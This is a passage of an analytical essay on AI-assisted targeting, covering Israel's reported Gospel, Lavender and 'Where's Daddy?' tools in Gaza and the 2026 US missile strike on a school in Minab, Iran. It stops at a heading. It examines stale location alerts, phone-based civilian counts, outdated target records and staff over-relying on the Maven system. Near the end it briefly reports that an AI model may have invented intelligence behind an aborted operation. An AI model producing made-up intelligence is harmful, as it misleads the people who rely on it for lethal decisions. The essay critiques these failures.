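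The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes a statement of 2 November 2023 in which the IDF said the system uses automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military's AI-based target centre had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas staff had once produced about 50 a year for Gaza. The IDF describes the Gospel as a program that suggests objects for an analyst to examine. An anonymous source from the target centre said that staff had no time to examine a target in depth and felt that their superiors judged them by the number they produced.

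"Where's Daddy?" reportedly tracked people the army had already marked, and alerted an officer when one of them came home. Abraham's sources said officers preferred to attack men at home because the men were easier to find there. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The IDF does not discuss the tool in either of its two statements, though it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

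Human Rights Watch argues that phone location data is too inaccurate to show that a particular person is in a particular place. Cell towers give only an approximate position, and people in a war often change phones or lose them. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that it could not document when or where the army used any of these tools, or what other intelligence its officers used with them.

### From the alert to the bomb

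An alert that a man has come home is out of date as soon as he leaves again. One of Abraham's sources recalled a man whom officers believed to be at home at 8 pm. The air force bombed the house at 3 am, and the officers then learned that he and his family had moved to another house. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home when the intended target was not there. One said that a man might come home in the evening and then sleep elsewhere, perhaps underground. Officers sometimes checked a man's location again, but at other times they settled for knowing that he had been there "in the last few hours".

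Kingsley reports a similar case from mid-November 2023. The air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women, and he survived because he had left. Eight officers said there were so many attacks that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. Abraham and Kingsley both relied on anonymous officers, so they may share some sources, but the details of the two cases differ.

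On 10 October 2023, an Israeli strike on an apartment building in Gaza's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people. According to +972 Magazine, Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. Nobody has shown whether a phone alert played any part in the attack.

The exponential formula for how records age can also show the effect of a delay before a strike. Suppose a man at home is equally likely to leave at any moment, and leaves after ten hours on average. The chance that he has gone is about 2% ten minutes after the alert and 50% after seven hours. The ten-hour average is invented, and a man who has gone to bed is less likely to leave than one who has stopped for dinner. But the example helps explain why batching attacks could be a problem. B. recalled that the air force would come at 5 am and bomb all the houses that officers had marked.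 By then, a man who came home at 8 pm would have had nine hours to leave.

If the targeted man has left, the house is usually no longer a military objective, because only his presence made it one. Article 57 would require an attacker who knew this to cancel the strike, but the attacker would have to check again to find out. Abraham's sources describe alerts when a person arrives but none when a person leaves. A departure alert would help, although it would fail if the man left his phone in the house.

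### Counting people by counting phones

A strike on a home also depends on an estimate of how many other people are inside. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time checking how many people were in a house before the air force bombed it. Seventeen soldiers and officials told Kingsley that officers now routinely used a simple model when they lacked better data.

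The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. This part is well documented, because officers showed journalists the map in October 2023. One of them, Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha, called the system not "100 percent perfect" but good enough for making decisions. The next step, which rests on anonymous sources, was to assume that the residents of each building had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector:

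estimated occupants = prewar residents × (phone activity now ÷ phone activity before the war)

Suppose that 20 people lived in a building before the war and that phone activity in the district has since fallen by 75%. The estimate for the building is 20 × 0.25 = 5 people. This is correct for the original residents if 15 of them fled. But if 25 displaced relatives have moved in, there are 30 people inside. With a limit of 20 civilians, an officer could approve the strike based on the estimate, even though the true number exceeds the limit.

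The relatives' own phones would hardly change the result. Gaza's 2.3 million people, divided among 620 sectors, average about 3,700 per sector, so 25 arrivals would change the estimated fall in the sector's population from 75% to about 74.3% and raise the estimate for the building from 5 people to 5.1.

The estimate can be wrong for individual buildings even if the figure for the whole district is right. For example, if 100 buildings each housed 20 people and 500 of the 2,000 residents remain, the estimate is five people per building. If those 500 gather for safety in 20 of the buildings, each of those holds 25 people and the other 80 are empty. Three officers told Kingsley that the model did not account for this tendency to cluster. An alert that the target is at home makes the problem worse because it tends to select occupied buildings, which in this example each hold five times the estimate.

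Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* compares the method with the Allied estimate of German tank production in the Second World War. Mathematicians used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Conventional intelligence had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The mathematicians were estimating a national total, however. Phone activity may likewise give a useful total for a district but still be a poor guide to who is in one house.

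Power cuts can distort the district figure too. If half of a district's residents have left and half of the remaining phones have no power, phone activity falls by 75% even though half the people are still there. Just Security adds that nobody outside the military knows whether the model allows for children and old people without phones. Not counting them need not affect the estimate if whole families leave together, because the formula compares phone use with its prewar level. But if people with phones leave and relatives without them stay, the estimate will be too low.

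The starting population figures may also have been old. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, along with population movements and a running count of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for. If officers used it to estimate how many civilians were present, they combined recent phone data with a population count about ten years old.

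Kingsley describes a strike that shows how large the error could be. On 16 November 2023, Israeli aircraft hit a three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City during what the military described as an attack on a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers said dozens of relatives had since moved in, and drew a family tree naming 52 people who were inside at the time. By their count, at least 42 died. The neighbourhood had largely emptied, so the formula would have predicted only a few people in the house, though nobody has published the estimate officers used for this strike.

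Officers sometimes used better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to listen to the people around him or trying to trace the phones of a building's other prewar residents, which could take more than an hour. But tracing them would have missed most of the people in the Malaka house, who had moved in later. The phone network had also failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so a search for phones might have suggested that the house was empty.

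The IDF says it assesses each strike individually, using several methods and all reasonably available information. A Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald gives some support to the claim that it used more than phone data. In the report, two people described software that also counted civilians by applying image recognition to drone footage. However, Kingsley found internal military assessments in which Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues throughout November and December 2023 to use drones more to check for civilians. According to those assessments, little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Senior American special operations officers also repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was badly inaccurate. The military did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model.

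Whether using the model was lawful depends largely on whether a better check was feasible. Just Security expects Israel to argue that it could not get more precise intelligence early in the war, and that an estimate was better than nothing. That may be true of some strikes. But Gaza is only about 25 miles long and drones fly over it around the clock, and Just Security argues that the military could observe any building there within minutes. A quick look from above might have missed a family indoors, but watching for a day or two would have been more likely to show people fetching water or children going in and out. Many of these targets were low-ranking men whom the military could have attacked later.

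### Verification at every stage

Wolf, a legal scholar, uses the reported tools as an example without assuming that the reports are true. Wolf argues that the duty to verify a target applies at every stage where a mistake could lead to an attack on civilians, and that care at one stage does not make up for carelessness at another. The military must first decide which categories of people it may lawfully attack and how to identify them. Staff then use that method to classify individuals. Once they have classified a man as a fighter, they must still establish where he is and confirm that the person there is him.

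Fighters in Gaza often wear no uniform, which makes them hard to distinguish from civilians. The software therefore has to use what Wolf calls proxy features, such as frequent changes of phone, which do not make anyone a lawful target but may suggest that a person is one. Wolf gives a hypothetical example in which 99% of the people with every chosen feature are real targets, but only half of the real targets have every feature. If officers also accept people with 90% of the features, they find more fighters but mark more civilians as targets. B. describes the same tradeoff when Lavender's threshold was lowered.

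Wolf accepts that armies may weigh the military disadvantage of a precaution against the lives it would save. Halving the error rate saves many more people if the system is wrong in 20% of cases than if it is wrong in 1%. An army that has not measured the system's error rate therefore cannot tell whether a further check justifies the disadvantage.

The IDF argues instead that ordinary human review is enough. An analyst examines each suggestion and the evidence behind it, an authorised intelligence officer approves the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. If these people do their work properly, the quality of the software's first suggestion matters less. Wolf agrees that human oversight is essential and sees no inherent reason for software to produce more false targets than people do.

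Human review only works if reviewers can see the errors. A 20-second check that a target is male will remove women from the list, but it will not reveal that a militant gave his phone to his brother. Listening to a man talk about his role is a much better test of who he is, but it does not show where he will be seven hours later. A reviewer who sees an estimate of five civilians and a limit of 20 has no reason to object unless the file also shows that the estimate came from a district average.

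Errors at different stages also compound. Suppose the software has picked the right man in 90% of cases, as the sample reportedly showed, and he is still at home in half of them. The strike then hits a fighter 45% of the time. If the building holds 30 civilians instead of the estimated five, the attacker endangers about 67 civilians for each fighter hit (30 ÷ 0.45), though the file lists five. No reviewer would see the figure of 67 if one officer checks the name, another the location and a third the expected civilian harm.

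Reviewing 37,000 people for an hour each would take 100 analysts 37 days, working ten hours a day. At 20 seconds each, the same analysts could finish in about two hours. One of Abraham's sources defended the short check, arguing that a junior militant was not worth the staff time. However, the law does not require an army to attack everyone on its list, so the army could review and attack fewer people.

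Wolf's stages do not account for the delay between an alert and a strike. Wolf asks how often the tracking software would report a man at home when he had not arrived. If the man was at home, the 8 pm alert in Abraham's account was correct when it was issued, but it became wrong during the seven-hour wait. The location therefore needs checking again just before the strike, however reliable the alert was. Wolf leaves the separate question of how many civilians are in the building to the rules on limiting incidental harm.

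Later work has added more argument than independent evidence. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their paper on how the use of Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. In the documentary *Naza*, which won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September 2026, Israeli soldiers describe the army's methods. Abraham co-directed the film, so it isn't an independent check on his earlier reporting. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

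The military could have tested its own figures by finding out who had died, but eleven officers told Kingsley that it rarely tried to count civilian deaths, even when it reviewed a strike. Abraham's sources said that for junior targets the army dropped its usual post-strike checks to save time, so officers often did not know whether the strike had killed the intended man.

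## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. The American record of the building had been wrong for about ten years, whereas in Gaza information about a man's location could become wrong within hours. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so information from the American side comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. The building's history is easier to check because commercial satellites had photographed it for years.

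### A school on a former naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The Los Angeles Times reports that the work was complete by 2017 at the latest, and describes a 2018 image with a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. An image from December 2025 shows many people playing in the school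 yard, according to CNN reporting cited in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), from China's Xinhua news agency.

Differences of a year or two are normal in this kind of evidence, because two satellite images can show only that a wall went up sometime between them. It is less clear when lessons began, and officials told The New York Times that they did not know exactly when the school opened. An Associated Press (AP) reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, puts the conversion more than a decade before the strike.

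Public information was enough to locate the school. Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of the school's official website, which placed it next to an IRGC compound. But as of 2020, MIDB, the main American target database, held no public information of this kind.

The school had ties to the Guard. A teachers' union representative told the AP that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers on the base next door, and others were local children. Femena's *The children of Minab* (2026) mentions fathers who were labourers and teachers. Children are civilians whatever their parents do, so these ties did not reduce the school's legal protection. But they might have made the change harder to recognise if officers were still coming and going with their children.

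Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. An active base would not explain why American forces aimed at the school building. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rules, a school should have its own entry even if it is inside a base.

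### The remark of 2019 and the reviews that followed

An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times. The tool was not linked to MIDB, and nobody passed the information to military commanders. At least two of the systems analysts use to annotate images have historically not been linked to MIDB.

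Accounts of this discovery differ. The New York Times had earlier reported, according to a summary in the Los Angeles Times, that the analyst noticed the building appeared to be a school and told one other person. An American official told the AP that the analyst had identified it as a school, but that word had not spread far enough among the intelligence and military staffs. CNN reported that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

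These are probably descriptions of the same event, but the remark's exact wording matters. A later reader would have had reason to take the building out of the target database at once if the analyst wrote that it was a school, but only to look again if the analyst mentioned just new walls and entrances. Nobody has published the remark, and it is not public whether the analyst formally requested a change to the database.

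The building was reviewed several more times over the following years, and nobody updated the database. Poor software can lose one analyst's note, but the repeated omission is harder to explain because each later reviewer had a new chance to compare the building with its description. The published accounts do not establish what those reviewers looked at, or whether their task included checking the building's use.

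Targeting officials were reportedly using images that had not been updated in seven years, which would date them to about 2019. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that these images did not show the school. This is difficult to reconcile with commercial images, which showed the playground by 2018. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or too poor to show markings on the ground. Otherwise, the playground was visible in their images and nobody compared it with the written description, in which case a newer image might not have helped.

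The images' age could better explain another apparent mistake in the same attack, a hit on what is now a medical clinic. New walls separated that building from those around it in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Israel* (2026) found a clear impact on the clinic's roof after 28 February. An analyst working from a 2019 image could have seen a playground at the school but not the clinic's new walls.

If the 90-day limit on the age of images used for a collateral damage estimate still applied and staff followed it, somebody had recent images of the compound and failed to recognise the school. If staff also used the seven-year-old images for the estimate, those images were years older than the limit allowed.

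Several organisations shared responsibility for the building's record. Each entry in the target database has an agency assigned to keep it current, and for this one it was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a person familiar with the process told The Washington Post. The DIA sent Central Command data on the building, with a code that marked it as a military target, and officers there used that old data to create the strike coordinates, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

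It's not clear what the Americans thought the building was. Most accounts say it was labeled as an IRGC or naval facility. But one person told the Post in March that it was on the approved target list as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot target in the same area. Those descriptions may refer to different buildings in the compound, or come from people who had seen only part of the file. If one file did describe the same building in conflicting ways, a reviewer could have noticed this without new intelligence.

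### More than 1,000 targets in a few days

The United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. Staff also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and another person familiar with the planning did not know whether the school was one of them.

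In the last days of February, just after talks with Iran collapsed, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Officials involved in the investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site, still wrongly classified as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's objectives. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The plan was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so it is not surprising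 that a supposed naval site was among the recommended first-day targets.

Three people told CNN that the MIDB database and MARS, its intended replacement, both flagged information on Iranian targets as out of date and in need of fresh vetting. Two of the three said that senior commanders went ahead anyway for reasons of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the White House and the Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the account.

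Analysts did not have time to update every target. They began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed the greatest threat to American forces, and left many fixed sites for later. It made sense to check mobile targets first, but commanders then struck fixed sites that analysts had not yet checked. They could have left those sites off the first day's list, since a real naval building would still have been there a week later.

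Laurie Blank, who was a special counsel at the Pentagon under President Biden, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to excuse with planned targets, especially when a country starts the operation by choice and isn't responding to an attack. Commanders could answer that waiting makes targets harder to hit, because crews and equipment disperse once a war begins. The strength of that answer depends on what they expected to find inside the building, which nobody has disclosed.

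The New Indian Express reported that confidence in the site's military classification remained high as intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed it. This seems to conflict with CNN's report of warnings in the databases. Both could be accurate if so many Iranian records had warnings that reviewers stopped treating a warning as a reason to doubt a record.

Repeated approval can also make an unreliable record look reliable. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a building is a school. If they check independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3% (0.5⁵). If the other four rely on the first reviewer's reading of the label, the chance is still 50%.

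### Vetting and the civilian-harm team

Target vetting, the review that should have tested the old classification, remained optional under the Pentagon's doctrine of April 2026. Officials normally use it to consider new images and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for attacks on the opening day of a campaign.

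The newspaper reports that Central Command vetted targets before the war. But three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, and CNN's sources described records that still needed it. It is not public whether anyone vetted the Minab building, which images they used if they did, or who gave the final approval.

What the Pentagon needs to fix depends partly on whether anyone vetted the building. If nobody did, requiring vetting for every first-day target might have prevented the strike. If reviewers did vet it and missed a school with a painted playground, requiring more vetting would do little good unless the method also changed.

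The civilian-harm teams that the Pentagon built up after the Kabul strike might also have examined the site. About 200 people once did this work, Straight Arrow News reports, citing ProPublica. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of the programme and cut the staff to fewer than 20. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a few posts.

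No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to officials involved in the investigation. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were not mandatory.

The staffing cut meant that checking targets would take much longer. At 15 minutes per target, ten people working ten-hour days could check 1,000 targets in two and a half days, while one person would need 25 days. Fifteen minutes is enough to look at a recent image and search for a website, but not to resolve a difficult case.

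A full team might still have missed the school, and the officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions. But the team would have had a reasonable chance of identifying the school, because it had a playground and a website. A larger team would not have helped if commanders still kept it out of the planning.

The cuts also stopped the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from updating no-strike lists, Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who assessed civilian harm, told the AP. Bryant said it was well known in the Pentagon that the list was out of date. Updating it could have helped find schools that the national database had wrongly coded. The Pentagon's Inspector General reported on 13 May 2026 that the department had systematically failed to implement its civilian-harm policy, according to ScheerPost's opinion piece *The Investigation Into the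 Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

### The morning of 28 February

The strike took place on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and the sky over Minab was clear. Hundreds of pupils were probably inside the school when the staff learned that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am. The staff decided to send the children home and phoned parents to collect them. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

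A resident of Minab told the AP about a father who lived near the school and came at once for his ten-year-old son. The father offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, but they said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions. The AP checked details of such accounts against lists of the dead.

Accounts differ on when the missiles hit the school. The provincial governor said 10.45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). But Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal employee with two sons at the school, told the Post that a call came at about 11.10, and that he was waiting at the front door from about 11.20 when the attack began. He spoke in the presence of a local media organisation with government ties. The title of a report by Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The 11:30 Crime; the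 Minab Wound*, also supports the later time.

A satellite photographed the compound undamaged at about 10.30, which is consistent with either time. The New York Times found that the base came under attack again within about two hours of the first strikes there, so the governor could have been giving the time of the first explosions in the area. But the newspaper also concluded that the school was hit at around the same time as the base. If the later time is correct, the missiles arrived more than an hour and a half after the war began, while staff were still trying to get children out.

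Two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The journalist Jeremy Scahill, whose outlet Drop Site News interviewed survivors and rescuers, also described two direct hits in quick succession, in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*. The AP could not verify the number. Human Rights Watch counted at least eight points where explosive weapons had detonated in the whole compound, including the school.

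Middle East Eye's *Names and ages of children killed in strike on Iranian school* cites two first responders and a victim's parent who described a "double tap", in which a second missile killed sheltering survivors. The term often implies a deliberate delay to catch rescuers. Karyanipak remembered two more blasts five or ten seconds after the first, and a preschool teacher told Drop Site that the sounds were simultaneous. Five or ten seconds was long enough for children to hide under their desks but not for rescuers to arrive. An interval that short suggests that the Americans had assigned more than one missile to the target from the start.

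The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A video verified by The New York Times shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next to the school. Drop Site obtained photographs of missile fragments from the scene, and an independent weapons inspector identified the fragments as Tomahawk parts. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, and the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry also concluded that the missiles were American. The school building itself was on the American target list, so there is little reason to think that a missile aimed at the base went astray.

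### How many people died

The counts still differ partly because most foreign journalists could not enter the country, the government shut down the internet, and families feared punishment for speaking to outsiders.

| Who made the count | Deaths | Children among them | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, by that evening | At least 108 bodies | Not given | AP, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
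| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 | WBOI |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | At least 123 | AP, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Femena | 168 | Not given | Femena |
| Iranian officials | At least 175 | "Most" | The New York Times |
| Iranian state media, as CNN gave it | 182 | 168 | Aydogan |

The highest figure, 182 deaths, probably comes from a misunderstanding. CNN reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, but the AP describes 168 as state media's total for all the dead, and Airwars also gives 168 as its upper limit. Someone could easily have mistaken the total for a count of children and then added the teachers again.

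Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, which is the most reliable minimum for the death toll. All 123 children on its list were 13 or younger. The 34 adults include 26 staff members and five parents who each lost at least one child in the strike. Airwars estimated that between 95 and 111 people were injured. Iranian officials repeatedly called the school a girls' school, although IranWire notes that boys were among the dead.

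### What a last look could have shown

Aerial video of the Minab school that morning would probably have shown that it was not a working naval building. Pupils had arrived through the public entrances, and parents were collecting small children after staff began telephoning. An observer could have recognised the problem without knowing about the school beforehand. Even a few minutes of video could have been enough, if the picture was sharp enough to tell children from adults and the observer was watching the right gate.

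A cruise missile leaves less opportunity to act on such a picture than a drone strike does. The launch position is not public, but a Tomahawk covering 500 kilometres at 880 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, would take about 34 minutes. If it hit the school at 10.45, somebody would have had to check the picture by about 10.10 to stop the launch. Pupils were inside by then, although many of them may have been out of sight in classrooms. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks to a different target in flight, but only if somebody sees the problem in time and has the authority to send the order.

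No official has publicly said that a drone or other sensor was watching the school that morning, or that anyone was assigned to check it again before impact. A launch crew receives coordinates and normally cannot see the target. A satellite photographed the compound at about 10.30, minutes before the time the governor gave for the strike. But commercial images usually take longer than that to reach an analyst, and an image sharp enough to rule out roof damage may still be too coarse to show a child.

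Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the duties under customary international law to verify a target and to call off an attack once a mistake becomes apparent. If nobody was watching, the second duty may never have arisen, so whether the United States met its obligations would depend mainly on the checks it made before launch.

Planners could also have checked the school before any last look ahead of the strike. They could have observed it on any school morning in the preceding months, or examined an old image of its playground on any day.

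Correcting the record would have taken the school off the target list, but it would not have made the children safe. The attack hit at least seven other points in the compound, some of them possibly lawful targets, and took place during school hours. If the planners had known about the school, they would have had to include it in their estimate of civilian harm from each strike on the base. The obvious precaution would have been to attack at night, when the classrooms were empty.

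### The unpublished investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to officials involved in the inquiry. An American official was more cautious, telling the AP that the military knew at once that it had struck targets in the area but needed time to verify that one was a school. Within a week, staff had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the military's standard review of what a strike hit. Three sources told Cohen that these stages indicated American responsibility (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN).

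Reuters first reported on 5 March that American forces were probably responsible for the strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two days later President Trump told reporters that Iran had done it. On 11 March The New York Times reported the military's preliminary finding that the strike was an American mistake and that officers had used outdated DIA data. Officials said they did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data. According to Michigan Public (2026), the United States then opened a formal investigation, which an official expected to take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

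Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead the inquiry. The general submitted a report in April, but it went to Central Command, which had conducted the strike, and it remains under review there. An American official told Cohen that the inquiry had to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is plausible given the 2019 remark and the reviews after it, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon has not published even a partial account of what it already knows. The Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month, and it published its Kunduz investigation in less than seven months.

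As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the DIA to begin the third stage of a battle damage assessment of the strike. In this stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the lack of a request unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They linked it to events in 2025, when a DIA assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them, and the agency's director later lost his job.

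The American official offered another explanation, that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and the two could not run at the same time. One of Cohen's sources said they could. There is a fair argument for keeping the DIA at a distance, since its data was part of the problem. But another agency or a mixed team could have done the same work, which might have established who had access to which images of the school, and when.

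Sources told Cohen that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from their interviews and allowed only a handful of officers to see it. This secrecy could have kept commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran from using the information to check for other records with the same defect.

Pressure from Congress has not produced the report. At a hearing in May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked Cooper why the United States had not acknowledged the mistake quickly, as it had in earlier cases, according to Common Dreams. Cooper told Congress that he was committed to transparency. On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the complete investigation and a public version by 20 July, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). On 14 July, President Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody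 would ever be able to say what happened. He also accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

In October, people familiar with the discussions said that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. They said the timing was not final. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. In early December, there was still no sign of a published report.

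Both houses of Congress have included provisions in their draft defence bills to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. For months, officials have described the investigation as nearly complete, but the deadline would not start until the Pentagon declared it finished.

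## The dispute over what part AI played at Minab

Hardly anyone disputes that the American record of the Minab school was wrong. People who agree on most of the facts still disagree about why the error led to a missile strike, and variously blame analysts, software, haste or the Pentagon as an institution. The remedy depends on the cause. If analysts neglected a database, the Pentagon needs more analysts or better software to help them, but if officers trusted software to make a check it did not make, more software could add to the danger.

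### Blaming the people who kept the records

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI, partly because the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic had put military AI in the news. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published on the news site Semafor, reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign instead blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists long before a war. These sources said that those who built the lists did not recognise the changes in the images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database.

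The former officials thought the software was incidental to the strike because of the type of target. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while planners would have chosen the Minab compound in advance from a list the United States had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally have looked at the compound again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but nobody told Semafor whether they did.

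Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more material than people can, and a simple internet search might have found the school. This is plausible for a program that has web access and is told to search. But no public account describes Maven running such a search on its targets, so the argument does more to support buying a different tool than to show that Maven, the one Central Command used, was not at fault.

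The best evidence for blaming the record-keepers is that the entry was wrong for about ten years, and several reviewers missed the error before Maven became central to American operations. A paper list would have contained the same mistake. However, Albergotti's sources spoke in March, when the formal inquiry had barely begun, and they described normal practice, which staff may not have followed in the last days of February. They also explained how the error survived in the database better than how it got through the final checks.

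Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told Semafor that users might end up "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said this had already happened.

### Expecting Maven to notice

Those officials told the Los Angeles Times that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear where that expectation came from. The Hindustan Times credits the same findings to Bloomberg, so the two newspapers' accounts probably come from one set of interviews and do not confirm each other.

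The officials described a check that some staff may have skipped because they thought the software had done it. They did not say that Maven misread an image or invented a target, so their complaint is narrower than the phrase "overreliance on AI" suggests.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and said there was no evidence against its software. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract.

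Palantir's account of the contract and the officials' account of the staff may both be right. The contract does not settle whether the design was safe, because a company that knows its users tend to expect too much can put a warning on the screen. Palantir also had people close to the users. Several former senior military officials now work for the company, and some of them have high-level security clearances and keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. It is not public whether any of them knew what the staff expected.

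After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible, though it doesn't show that Palantir had promised one. Similarly, under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, but may use it to show that a precaution was possible if the defendant denies it.

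Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, cites public reports of "an AI-targeting platform relying on outdated geospatial data" at Minab. It also mentions an operation that the military aborted after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that an AI model may have made up. The senators' material does not prove either report. If both are true, the failures need different remedies, because checking the original source would expose an invented fact but would not catch an error in the source itself, as at Minab.

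### Do people defer to a machine?

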